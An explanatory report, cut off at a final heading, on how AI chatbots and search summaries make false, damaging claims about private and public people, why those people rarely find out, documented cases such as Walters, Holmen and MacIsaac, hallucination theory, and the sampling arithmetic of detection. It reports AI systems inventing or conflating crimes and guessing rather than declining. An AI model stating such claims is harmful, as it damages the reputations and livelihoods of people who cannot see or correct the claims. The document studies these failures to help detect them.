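# Detecting harmful false AI statements about people who never see them

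## How a false statement about someone can stay hidden from them

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the AI summaries that Google places above its search results, sometimes make false and damaging statements about real people, for example that they committed a crime, were sued or were suspended. Usually only the person who asked the question sees the answer. The person it describes is not notified, so they cannot correct the error.

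Detecting false statements about people is a separate problem from accuracy and liability. Accuracy tests measure how often a model errs across thousands of questions. Defamation and data protection law offer remedies to people who can already identify the words that hurt them. Neither brings a particular false statement to the attention of the person it concerns. The problem also extends beyond public figures. Binns and Edwards (2024) point out in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* that conventional media seldom defamed ordinary people, whereas a language model can produce false content about anyone in its training data, which covers much of the internet.

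Each such incident involves three parties. The *subject* is the person an AI output is about. The *reader* is someone else who receives the output, such as an employer, a landlord, a customer or a neighbour. The *provider* is the company or body that runs the AI system.

### Fabrication and conflation

Suppose a physiotherapist runs her own practice in a small town. The little public information about her consists of an entry in the professional register, a web page with her opening hours, and a photograph in the local paper after a charity run. A woman she has never met, who has the same first name and surname, lives in a city some hours away. That woman was convicted of fraud, and the regional press covered her trial. A landlord who is thinking of letting a flat to the physiotherapist asks a chatbot about her.

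The answer might state that her professional regulator once suspended her for billing patients for sessions that never took place. No regulator did so, and no document contains the claim. This is a *fabrication*, a false statement that the model makes up without a source.

Or the answer might state that she has a fraud conviction. The conviction is real and the press reported it correctly, but it belongs to someone else with the same name. This is a *conflation*, a false statement made by attaching one person's facts to another. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls the mechanism "entity conflation". Binns and Edwards mention a real case of each kind: an invented embezzlement by the radio host Mark Walters, and a terrorist's record attached to Jeffrey Battle, a technology expert with the same name.

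Checking is more likely to cast doubt on the suspension than on the fraud conviction. A landlord who looks for the suspension finds nothing, which might at least make him wonder. If he looks for the conviction, he finds newspaper reports of an actual trial, with the right name in the headline, and becomes more certain. To see the mistake, he would need a date of birth, a photograph or an address, and would have to think to compare them.

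### An answer with one reader

If the local newspaper had printed that the physiotherapist was a convicted fraudster, she would probably have known within hours. Every copy would have carried the same words, so her patients, colleagues and relatives would have read them, and someone would have phoned her. She could then have found the article in an archive or through a search engine, quoted the false sentence to the editor and demanded a correction.

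An AI answer has almost none of these properties. The system composes it on request and shows it to one reader. Unless that reader shares the conversation or pastes the text somewhere public, no archive or search index normally holds a copy. The next person to ask gets different words. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-generated search answers on the discussion site Reddit, describes a response as "one draw from a distribution" rather than a fixed output.

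Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, can differ each time someone submits the same query. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, submitted 100 queries twice at the same moment. On average, 66% of all the sources cited in either AI Overview appeared in both, compared with 78% for the ordinary search results. Trivial edits, such as adding a question mark or writing "what's" for "what is", cut a rank-weighted measure of that agreement by a further 29%. Where the sources changed, the text tended to change too. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, compared summaries for the same query on different days and found identical text in 0.06% of pairs. Those were trending queries, so some of the change reflects the news, and neither study set out to look up private people. The figures mostly show changes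 in wording and sources, which do not necessarily change the substance.

If the physiotherapist grows suspicious and asks a chatbot about herself, it generates a new answer, so an accurate one proves little about what the landlord saw. She also may not guess what he asked. He might have typed her name alone, asked whether she would be a reliable tenant, or pasted in her whole application. Binns and Edwards contrast this with a traditional database, where an engineer can list and test every possible query that returns a given person's data. A language model accepts any text as input, and small changes in the input can produce quite different outputs.

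Such a statement can be harmful and libelous even when its audience is small. In libel law, communicating a statement to one third party counts as publishing it, according to a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy at Reason and the British law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In print, a libel that circulated more widely tended to do more damage and was also more likely to reach its subject. Private answers break that link, because a hundred people could each receive some version of the fraud story in separate conversations without there being any single text for the physiotherapist to come across.

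### Chatbots, search summaries and reports

AI statements about people reach readers through three main channels, which differ in what the reader knows and in what trace remains.

A chatbot answer is the simplest case. The reader types a name and a question, and the model replies either from patterns it learned in training or after a web search, whose results it may cite. The reader has knowingly chosen to use AI. The reply stays in the reader's account, and the provider may keep a copy.

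People can read an AI search summary without choosing to use AI. They google a name, and a paragraph of prose appears above the links. According to Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews reach more than 2 billion users, who may not realise that a machine wrote what they are reading. Whether an overview appears depends on the query. Xu and colleagues got one for 13.7% of trending queries, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Grossman and colleagues got one for 51.5% of a representative set of real users' queries, and for 93.8% of questions asking what a named American politician is known for. It is unknown how often a search for a small-town physiotherapist's name would produce one.

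Google has argued that its system is less likely than a chatbot to make things up, because it writes these summaries from retrieved web pages. Xu and colleagues split the summaries they collected into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the pages it cited. They found that 11% were unsupported. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with about 4% of the claims and did not address another 7%. An unsupported claim may still be true, but retrieval can lead the system to confuse people, because a search for a name can return pages about someone else who shares it. In a case that Techdirt reported in July 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two publishers after AI Overviews had tied them to scams. The court found that the system had confused the publishers with other, dubious companies and drawn connections that none of the linked sources contained.

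The remaining channel is the AI-written report or score that a business obtains before it hires, houses or deals with someone. The practice is growing in hiring. HR Dive cites a LinkedIn survey in which 93% of recruiters said they were increasing their use of AI in 2026. A class action against Eightfold, whose software Microsoft and PayPal use to vet applicants, suggests how little applicants may see. *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool* (Kulp, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege Eightfold compiles reports that applicants can neither view nor correct. Eightfold calls the allegations meritless and says it works only with data that candidates share or its customers supply. Nobody disputes that it gives candidates a score between zero and five. Outten & Golden's *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a summary by the plaintiffs' lawyers, also alleges that a language model produces the scores from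 personal data, much of it inaccurate. *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (MLex, 2026) reports that Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency.

Whatever the court decides about Eightfold, scoring can hide a false statement from the recruiter as well as from the person it describes. A recruiter could see that the physiotherapist scored two out of five without seeing the false statement about fraud that lowered the score.

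Banks and businesses run similar checks, called due diligence, on people they are about to deal with. Addleshaw Goddard warned that compliance teams were already flagging people because of unverified online allegations, that those people could lose business or bank accounts as a result, and that generative AI might make this a much bigger issue. Xapien, a company that makes AI research software, has since announced a joint product with Dow Jones that builds a due diligence report in as little as five minutes. According to A-Team Insight, the reports link to the original articles, and the product has safeguards against hallucination, or AI fabrication. Xapien also lists entity resolution among its techniques, meaning software that decides whether two records concern the same person. A conflation is an error in that decision, and links alone protect against it less well than against fabrication,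 so much depends on how well the software works for common names and people with few records.

A landlord screening tenants could also receive a report of this sort, or could save money by asking a chatbot instead. One advantage of the report for its subject is that it tends to stay in a file, so somebody could later ask for a copy.

### Four steps to discovery

*Discovery* is the moment when the subject, or someone able to act, learns of a false statement. Any method of detection has to complete four steps to get there, whichever channel the statement came through:

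1. Someone obtains the output. Knowing that chatbots make mistakes about people in general does not help the physiotherapist. Somebody needs the actual words, or at least an answer from the same system that repeats the error.
2. Someone recognises that it is false. This takes *ground truth*, reliable information against which to check the statement. A court record with a date of birth would settle the matter of the fraud conviction. For a claim that she is rough with elderly patients there may be no record to consult.
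3. Someone recognises that it is harmful. An answer with the wrong graduation year is false and costs her nothing. Harm also depends on who is reading: the false statement that she has closed her practice hardly matters to a landlord but loses her a patient.
4. Someone tells a person or body who can act. The provider can block or correct the statement, the reader can reconsider a decision, and the subject can press either of them to do so.

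The person described is no better off if the detection process stops before the end. A researcher who collects ten thousand AI answers about named people but checks none of them has not found any false statements. A reader who notices a mistake and closes the window without reporting it has done nearly all the work, but only he benefits.

The steps are hard to complete because no single party has everything they require. The reader sees the output but usually doesn't know whether it is true. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) write in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that false statements "read just like the true ones" and may come with made-up quotations from reputable publications. Occasionally a reader knows better. Tedone (2026) observes in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the only recipient of the statement in the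 Walters case recognised at once that it was wrong. The landlord has never met the physiotherapist, so he lacks that advantage, and he has little reason to raise the matter with her. He picks another tenant, and she hears only that the flat has gone.

The physiotherapist would recognise the statement as false almost immediately if she could see it, but complaint procedures tend to be designed for people who already have. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to keep inaccurate personal information out of ChatGPT's responses. Applicants must provide, among other details, links to the specific chats in which the information appears. The chat that led to her losing the flat is in the landlord's account. She could start her own chat and send OpenAI that link, but only if the same error appeared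 there.

That leaves the provider, which may hold the landlord's conversation along with those of millions of other people but still not know that the statement is false. The physiotherapist has no fraud conviction but her namesake does, and the conversation may not show which woman the landlord meant. Even after a complaint, OpenAI assesses accuracy from the evidence sent by the person complaining and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". The harm is even harder for the provider to see, because it happens after the conversation ends, when the landlord rings somebody else.

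Providers and developers can test for false statements before anyone complains. Before releasing the language model Apertus 1.5, its developers ran a test called "Private Person Defamation". *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the danger as a user who looks up a real person and gets partly incorrect, prejudicial information, which is the landlord's situation. The testers tried to get the model to describe a nonexistent lawsuit and to write biographies that identified a real private person but got the person's life wrong. Results varied widely by name and language. Most attempts ended in a refusal, and the model almost always rejected the false premise of a lawsuit, except in the one language tested that has little training text. A test like this can show how prone a model is to such errors, but it covers only the names the testers chose, which are unlikely to include a physiotherapist in a small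 town.

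## How the known victims found out

The physiotherapist never learns what the landlord read, but in a few real cases that have become public, the subject came across the false statement or heard about it from someone else. The table lists eleven such subjects, ten people and one company, grouped by how they found out. Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, has two rows because he sued two providers. The word "alleged" marks a claim that no court has tested.

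| Subject | Date | System | False claim | Type | Route of discovery | Harm before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | Early 2023 | ChatGPT | Went to prison for bribery | Closer to conflation | People who knew of the answer told him | None reported |
| Jonathan Turley, US law professor | Early 2023 | ChatGPT | Sexually harassed a student | Fabrication | A fellow law professor emailed him | None reported |
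| Mark Walters, US radio host | May 2023 | ChatGPT | Embezzled from a gun-rights group | Fabrication | A friend saw the answer and word reached him by phone | None, by his own testimony |
| Reuben Binns, Oxford academic | June 2023 | Unidentified model behind a website | Gave a quotation he never gave | Fabrication | Reporters asked him about it | None reported |
| Robby Starbuck (Meta case) | Settled August 2025 | Meta AI | Took part in the 6 January riot, denied the Holocaust (alleged) | Fabrication (alleged) | Reportedly a screenshot posted online | Unclear |
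| Ashley MacIsaac, Canadian fiddler | December 2025 | Google AI Overview | Had convictions for sexual offences | Conflation, by his account | A concert host confronted him | A concert, cancelled as he found out |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen, Norwegian private citizen | August 2024 | ChatGPT | Murdered two of his sons | Fabrication | Asked ChatGPT who he was | None known |
| Martin Bernklau, German journalist | August 2024 | Microsoft Copilot | Abused children | Unclear | Reportedly asked Copilot about himself | None reported |
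| Jeffery Battle, US aerospace educator | Sued July 2023 | Microsoft Bing | Went to prison for levying war against the US | Conflation | Unclear | Damage to his work and family (alleged, timing unclear) |
| Wolf River Electric, US solar company | Sued March 2025 | Google AI Overview | Faced a lawsuit from the state attorney general (alleged) | Fabrication (alleged) | Unclear | Cancelled contracts (alleged, timing unclear) |
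| James Keene, US author | May 2025 | Google AI Overviews | Is serving life for three murders (alleged) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Robby Starbuck (Google case) | Sued October 2025 | Google's Bard and Gemini | Committed sexual assault and other crimes (alleged) | Fabrication (alleged) | Unclear | A parents' group relied on the answers (alleged, timing unclear) |

### Told by someone else

Four of the subjects learned of the false statements from another person. One was Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne. According to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023), members of the public alerted him; according to the South China Morning Post, friends and colleagues did. ChatGPT had falsely described him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal of the early 2000s who had served time in prison for it. The scandal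 was real, but Hood was the whistleblower, so the error is closer to a conflation than a fabrication.

Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, learned what ChatGPT had written about him when Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, emailed him. Volokh had asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors was a problem at American law schools, and asked for at least five examples with newspaper quotations. One of the examples was Turley, whom a former student had supposedly accused after a class trip to Alaska. The answer quoted a 2018 *Washington Post* article. In *Defamed by ChatGPT*, Turley (2023) writes that there was no such article, accusation or trip, and that he had never taught at Georgetown, where the answer placed him. ChatGPT appears to have invented accusations against two other law professors in the same reply.

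Mark Walters found out through two phone calls. In May 2023 his friend Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights website, wanted a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had just brought against Washington State's attorney general. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), filed when Walters sued the company, reconstructs what happened from the chat logs. Riehl pasted in a link to the lawsuit, and ChatGPT replied that it could not open web pages. He pasted the link again and got a summary of a different case, in which the foundation's unnamed treasurer was accused of embezzlement. When he tried once more, ChatGPT named the treasurer as Mark Walters. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) adds that ChatGPT then produced the full text of a complaint in this nonexistent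 case.

Riehl called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who told him that the story was invented. *He Was the First to Sue AI for Defamation* (Clements, 2025) reports that Gottlieb then called Walters. Walters remembers the call as coming on 5 May, his birthday, but it probably came a day or so earlier, because the logs cited by OpenAI show him trying to reproduce the error on 4 May. He and Riehl both re-entered Riehl's questions word for word that day, and neither got the false story again.

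Volokh had not typed Turley's name, nor Riehl Walters's, before the accusations appeared. Turley could have asked ChatGPT about himself without seeing the Alaska accusation. Walters looked for the accusation against him, with the exact wording in front of him, and found nothing. To find out, each man depended on the one reader who had happened to receive the answer.

Those readers were also much better placed than a landlord to spot a false statement and contact the right person. Volokh was studying AI libel and shared a profession with Turley. Riehl had known Walters for more than a decade, sat on the foundation's board and had access to the real lawsuit. He could see that the answer was wrong and knew whom to call.

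Reuben Binns, co-author of *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, learned from journalists that a website had attributed a made-up quotation to him. The site, The Enlightened Mindset, had published an article asking whether a robot played Hagrid in the *Harry Potter* films, and the article quoted Binns on robots and emotion. Futurism reports that its staff stumbled on the site and asked him about it. Binns had never said the words, though he told Futurism that he more or less agreed with them. The staff found similar fabrications about other people, mostly academics, including books that do not exist. Binns and his co-author, Edwards, assume that a language model wrote the quotation but say they have no proof.

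The article had been on the open web since January 2023, so the error should have been easy to find. Binns learned of it only around June, when somebody pointed it out.

A reader can also alert the victim unintentionally by posting a screenshot. Starbuck reportedly learned what Meta AI was producing about him when someone who disliked his campaigning posted an answer online. The post made a private answer public, so he could see and dispute it. This is probably most likely to help people whom others want to attack in public, since few people would bother to post a chatbot's remarks about, for example, a physiotherapist.

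### A cancelled concert

Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton, Canada, was due to play a concert in December 2025 for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax. The community confronted him with a Google AI Overview and then cancelled the concert, according to a Canadian Press report carried by CKOM. According to the lawsuit he filed in February 2026, the overview listed convictions for sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and placed him on the national sex offender registry. No court has tested his claims. The First Nation has publicly apologised to him.

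MacIsaac has said the material came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. If so, the AI conflated the two men, and an organiser who checked the material could have found genuine articles that seemed to confirm it.

MacIsaac found out because the First Nation had already booked him. It had to speak to him to cancel the concert, and it told him the reason and showed him the text. Had the organisers looked him up a few weeks earlier, while they were still choosing a performer, they could have hired someone else, and MacIsaac would have lost the same fee without knowing it. The landlord who turns down the physiotherapist is also still choosing, as is an employer who sifts applications before inviting anyone to interview.

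Even when a reader explains a decision, the victim learns about only that decision. MacIsaac had no way of knowing who else had seen the overview. He was afraid for his safety when he went on stage a few days later, and he told the Canadian Press, "I don't know how long this will follow me." Google Canada said in December that its overviews change often and that it uses such mistakes to improve the system. The lawsuit alleges that the company never contacted him, apologised or published a full retraction.

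Lost business may have alerted Wolf River Electric too. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's survey of the American cases, reports that the Minnesota solar company alleges customers cancelled contracts after an AI Overview claimed the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. The survey does not establish whether a customer gave that reason or the company found the overview first. Businesses keep records of their orders, so they can notice an unusual run of cancellations and look for the cause. Wolf River says it can document losses of hundreds of thousands of dollars. An individual who is turned down for three flats has no comparable pattern to investigate.

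### A man who looked himself up

Unlike MacIsaac, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, has no public profile and suffered no known loss. The digital rights organisation noyb (2025), which complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf, calls him a "regular person". He has never held public office, and nobody has ever accused him of a crime. He typed "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" into ChatGPT, a search that the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* dates to August 2024.

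The answer said Holmen had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder a third. It said the boys had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that their father had received 21 years in prison, the maximum in Norway. None of this had happened, but Trondheim is Holmen's home town, he has three sons, and the age gap was about right. Those details would make the story more believable to people who know him slightly, such as neighbours or other parents at school. Holmen told the BBC he was most frightened that someone could read it and believe it.

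Holmen completed most of the steps to discovery at once by asking ChatGPT about himself. He had the exact words, knew without a court record that they were false, and could see the harm they might do in his town. He also had the conversation link that OpenAI requests for removals. According to noyb, OpenAI still answered his complaint with a template.

His search could not show whether other people had received the same story, and there is no evidence that anyone did. noyb told the BBC that he had run several searches that day, including one for his brother's name, and had received several different false stories. It accepted that the earlier searches might have influenced the answer about his children. noyb said it could not investigate further because the model is a "black box" and OpenAI does not reply to requests for the data it holds on a person.

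Holmen's case shows that a false answer this serious can concern someone with no public life. He could find it by asking a single obvious question. Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, reportedly found out in much the same way. According to a news item cited by Binns and Edwards, Microsoft's Copilot called him a child abuser.

Jeffery Battle, who runs an aerospace education business, may be another example. His name differs by two transposed letters from that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *AI & Your Business* (2024) quotes his complaint, which alleges that anyone who searched Bing for his name saw a summary joining the two men's lives with the word "However". Knowing Machines says he "discovered" this but does not say who ran the search. If the complaint is right, Battle, unlike Walters, could have found what was said about him at any time by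 searching his own name. The full story may never become public, because he was representing himself and the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2024) sent the dispute to private arbitration.

It is also unclear how Keene found out, or how Starbuck did in his case against Google. Quinn Emanuel reports Starbuck's allegation that a "mom's group" relied on Google's answers while deciding whether to support his business ventures. He might have learned of the answers that way, or he might have heard about the group later. Google has argued that no identifiable audience relied on the answers.

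### The cases nobody hears about

The table does not show which methods of discovery work best. In four of the twelve cases another person alerted the victim, but nobody knows how many readers received a false statement and told no one. The share who speak up could be one in five or one in ten thousand. The table also can't provide an error rate, because that would require knowing how many answers AI systems give about people and checking a representative sample of them.

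Cases involving well-known people are more likely to be discovered and reported. Hood, Turley, Walters, Starbuck, Keene and MacIsaac all had some public standing before the false statements about them, so strangers had reasons to ask about them, acquaintances had reasons to warn them and newspapers had reasons to report what happened. This does not mean that models make more errors about well-known people. Holmen is the only clearly private person among the ten, and his case became known after an organisation that specialises in data protection complaints took it up.

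The cost of litigation keeps more cases out of court. Even Hood, a mayor with international press coverage, dropped his threat to bring what would have been the first defamation suit over ChatGPT. He told The Courier that he could not afford the tens of thousands of dollars it would take. The advice lawyers now give may reduce the number of suits further. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), written after Walters had lost in court, urges plaintiffs to gather proof that other people saw the false statement, believed it and acted on it. If only one person read the statement and told no one, its subject usually lacks that proof and has a weak case.

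Larger collections of cases do not solve this. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,705 entries from three repositories of AI incidents of all kinds and represents each entry by a single media article. The repositories hold publicly reported incidents, and an error that its subject never heard about has little chance of being reported.

The table has no clear example of the physiotherapist's situation, in which a private individual loses something because of a false answer and does not know why. Holmen is a private individual but has no known loss, and MacIsaac lost a concert but is well known. Battle comes closest, if his allegations of professional harm are correct. Public cases cannot show whether such situations are rare or are common but almost always hidden, which is possible because every way of finding out in the table would tend to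 fail for them.

### Errors that come back

Finding a false statement once may not be enough. Google's AI Overviews described James Keene as serving a life sentence for the murders of three women. Keene, whose story became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*, calls himself a former FBI operative. He says he complained to Google on 27 May 2025, again four days later, and once more after 27 June. His legal complaint of October 2026, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), alleges that Google apologised to him privately and blamed the statements on an unknown error by its AI platform.

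It also alleges that false summaries were still appearing sixteen months after Keene first wrote to Google. On 15 June 2026, an AI Overview again described him as serving a life sentence, this time in a named town in North Carolina. In July, another called him a "successful drug/gun dealer". In late September, one described him as a former drug kingpin and another as having been sentenced for a weapons conspiracy. Keene says that he never sold guns, never faced a weapons charge and was never a kingpin.

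These are unproven allegations from a man seeking damages, and Google had not yet responded to the new complaint when Bot Mutiny reported it. They include dates, quoted wording and the names of people who Keene says saw the same or similar results. If they are accurate, the original claim returned and other false claims appeared beside it. Blocking the sentence about the murders would not have stopped an overview from calling him a gun dealer. He would have had to keep checking, including for claims he had not thought of. One of the 2025 statements, about a murder conviction, appeared in response to a question about his net worth, where few people would think to look for it.

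Starbuck makes similar allegations against two companies. He said his lawyers sent Google several cease-and-desist letters over two years while its products kept producing false accusations of crimes (Deseret News, 2025). The legal scholar James Grimmelmann told Fortune that Meta had attempted some fixes, which Starbuck complained did not work. Both Starbuck and Keene had lawyers and a reason to keep looking. Someone who received an apology and assumed the matter was closed would probably not have noticed a recurrence.

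A false claim can also turn up in another company's product. The *Washington Post* looked into the accusation against Turley and found that Microsoft's Bing, which ran on an OpenAI model, was repeating it. Correcting ChatGPT alone might have left the Bing version in place.

Other errors seem to disappear. noyb accepts that ChatGPT became less likely to repeat the story about Holmen once OpenAI gave it web search, and OpenAI's brief doesn't record the embezzlement claim against Walters appearing again. But Walters's only evidence that the claim had gone was a couple of answers on 4 May that didn't include it.

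## What theory says about where errors fall and how many checks it takes

Public cases are a poor guide to who is most at risk, but statistical theory gives some reason to think that AI is more likely to fabricate claims about little-known people. Simple probability also shows how many answers someone would have to check to find an occasional error.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied what they call arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a rule. A model can learn arithmetic from examples and apply it to new sums, but it can only guess someone's birthday if the date wasn't in its training data.

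Their argument concerns base models, which developers train to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train these models further to behave as assistants, a stage called post-training.

The argument starts with an estimate of how much the training text leaves out. Suppose the text contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Eight give Albert Einstein's, and the other two come from the obituaries of two people whose birthdays appear nowhere else. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on work by Alan Turing, published a method for estimating the chance that the next statement from the same sources will be one the text lacks. The estimate is the share of statements that appear exactly once, here 2 in 10. Someone who had read any nine of the statements would find the tenth new only if it came from an obituary. That is true of two of the ten, so the next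 statement should be new about as often.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in a similar sense if it produces pieces of information roughly as often as they occur in the kind of text it learned from. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration. If a fifth of the birthday statements in the source text are ones a calibrated model has never seen, about a fifth of the birthday statements it produces will also be ones it has never seen.

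The model cannot tell which unseen statements are true. Each person has one real birthday and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that fifth will be false. Kalai and Vempala turn this into a lower bound:

false statements ≥ facts seen once − miscalibration − two small corrections

The first three terms are rates between 0 and 1, and miscalibration measures how far the model is from calibrated. One correction is small when possible falsehoods far outnumber facts, and the other shrinks as the training set grows. Kalai and Vempala also construct a simple calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once, so no general lower bound could be much higher than this one.

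Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also asked the chatbot model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

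Facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how much is missing from it, but they are not necessarily the facts a model gets wrong. Kalai and Vempala construct a simple model that correctly reproduces everything it saw in training and errs only on things it never saw. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) summarises their result by attributing hallucinations to the "long tail" of the training data, meaning the many facts that each appear rarely.

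The physiotherapist is in that tail. The training text may include her professional register entry and the caption of her charity-run photograph, once each. It probably contains nothing about where she trained, whom she has worked for or why she left her last job. If a landlord asks for a summary of her career, many answers would be plausible, and the model has little information to distinguish the true one. Einstein's career, by contrast, appears in thousands of documents, and models seldom get it wrong.

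Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship directly. They trained very simple language models on sets of 10,000 statements about films and varied how many of the statements appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false output rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which helps explain why the error rate climbed only half as fast as the share of once-seen facts. They also found a positive relationship in larger models given further training on biographies. The numbers varied a good deal between models, so the experiments support the direction of the effect more than any particular error rate.

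### What the bound leaves out

Kalai and Vempala simplify by assuming that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. They also assume that, given the training data, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other. Their model generates text without a question to prompt it.

Some of these assumptions make the bound conservative, since real training text contains errors that a model can repeat. But the assumption about unseen statements can make the bound too high, because a model can sometimes make an informed guess. For example, someone who treats patients in a small town probably trained in the same country. Kalai and Vempala accept that the messiness of the real world might reduce the minimum error rate.

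Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the same framework but do not require the model to be calibrated. They show that a model that makes statements outside its training data will, with high probability, make some false ones, and that more training data alone cannot eliminate these errors as long as the model keeps making such statements.

Three limits matter more for people in the physiotherapist's position. The first is that the theory counts all falsehoods equally. An invented suspension and a wrong graduation year are each one error, so the bound can't be used to estimate how often a model will falsely accuse someone.

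The bound also works best for questions with many possible wrong answers. One correction in Kalai and colleagues' version is 2 divided by the number of wrong answers. For birthdays that is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a regulator has ever suspended the physiotherapist, it is 2/1, which is larger than any possible error rate and leaves no bound. The theory is therefore more useful for a request to describe her than for a direct question about her record.

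The theory largely does not cover conflation. The namesake's fraud conviction may appear in dozens of news reports, so the model could reproduce it accurately. The answer is wrong only because the landlord meant a different woman. Kalai and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They say such ambiguities do not fit their definition of an error, because nothing in the question or the answer reveals the mistake. The bound therefore does not measure the risk to a person with few records of her own and a notorious namesake, which may be considerable.

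### A model that declines to answer

A model can avoid fabrication by saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in the sense the bound requires, because ordinary text rarely consists of people admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". Post-training can teach a model to decline, but this makes it worse at predicting text.

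Developers have had a reason not to go very far in training models to decline when unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most popular tests of AI models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Because a guess might earn the point, a model that always guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that declines when unsure.

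They showed the trade-off with four models that were current in late 2025. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, compared its two answers and declined to answer if they disagreed. For OpenAI's GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% but also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%, so the safer version scores lower on a test that counts only correct answers.

The safer version is clearly better for the physiotherapist, who loses nothing if a chatbot tells the landlord that it has no reliable information about her. Web search can also reduce errors, but Kalai and colleagues note that the usual scoring still rewards guessing when a search fails to find a confident answer. Declining is less likely to protect her from being confused with someone who has the same name. If a model finds ten consistent reports of a fraud conviction under her name, there is no obvious reason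 for its answer to be uncertain, and two answers based on those reports would agree.

### How many questions it takes to see a rare error

Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses the physiotherapist in 1 of every 500 answers about her. The probability that any one answer contains the accusation is *p* = 1/500, and the probability that it does not is 1 − *p*, or 499/500. If the answers are independent of each other, the probability that *n* answers in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of seeing the accusation at least once is therefore:

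1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Asking ten questions gives her a 2% chance of seeing the accusation. Asking 500 gives her only a 63% chance, because the accusation might turn up twice in one batch of 500 and not at all in the next. For a 95% chance, the probability of never seeing it in *n* questions has to fall to 5%, so (499/500)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(499/500), which is about 1,500 questions.

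| How often the accusation appears | Chance of seeing it in 10 answers | Questions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 answers | 65% | 29 |
| 1 in 50 | 18% | 149 |
| 1 in 500 | 2% | 1,497 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 29,956 |

The same formula applies to readers. If 500 different people each ask about her once, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them sees the accusation. Yet she could easily ask ten times herself and see nothing wrong.

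It also shows that Mark Walters could learn little from the two failed attempts to reproduce the embezzlement story. Even if each attempt had a one-in-five chance of producing the story, both would have failed 64% of the time.

Asking a question a few times can be enough to learn what a model usually does, but not to find rare errors. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined how often a model's refusals depend on chance, by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the same prompts under 20 combinations of random settings. A single answer matched the model's majority behaviour for 92.5% of prompts, and three answers raised this to 95%. But a false accusation in 1 answer out of 500 would almost never change the majority behaviour.

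The calculation assumes that every question has the same chance of producing the accusation, but that chance depends on the wording. Asking "Who is she?" 1,500 times reveals little about the answers to "Would she be a reliable tenant?" Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues more generally that a measured rate of harmful output depends on both the model and the test procedure. A more pointed question can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. If asking about professional misconduct produced the accusation 1 time in 20, asking 59 times would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But the pointed question may itself prompt the model to invent misconduct, and a landlord who asked something neutral might never see that error.

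### When a test finds nothing

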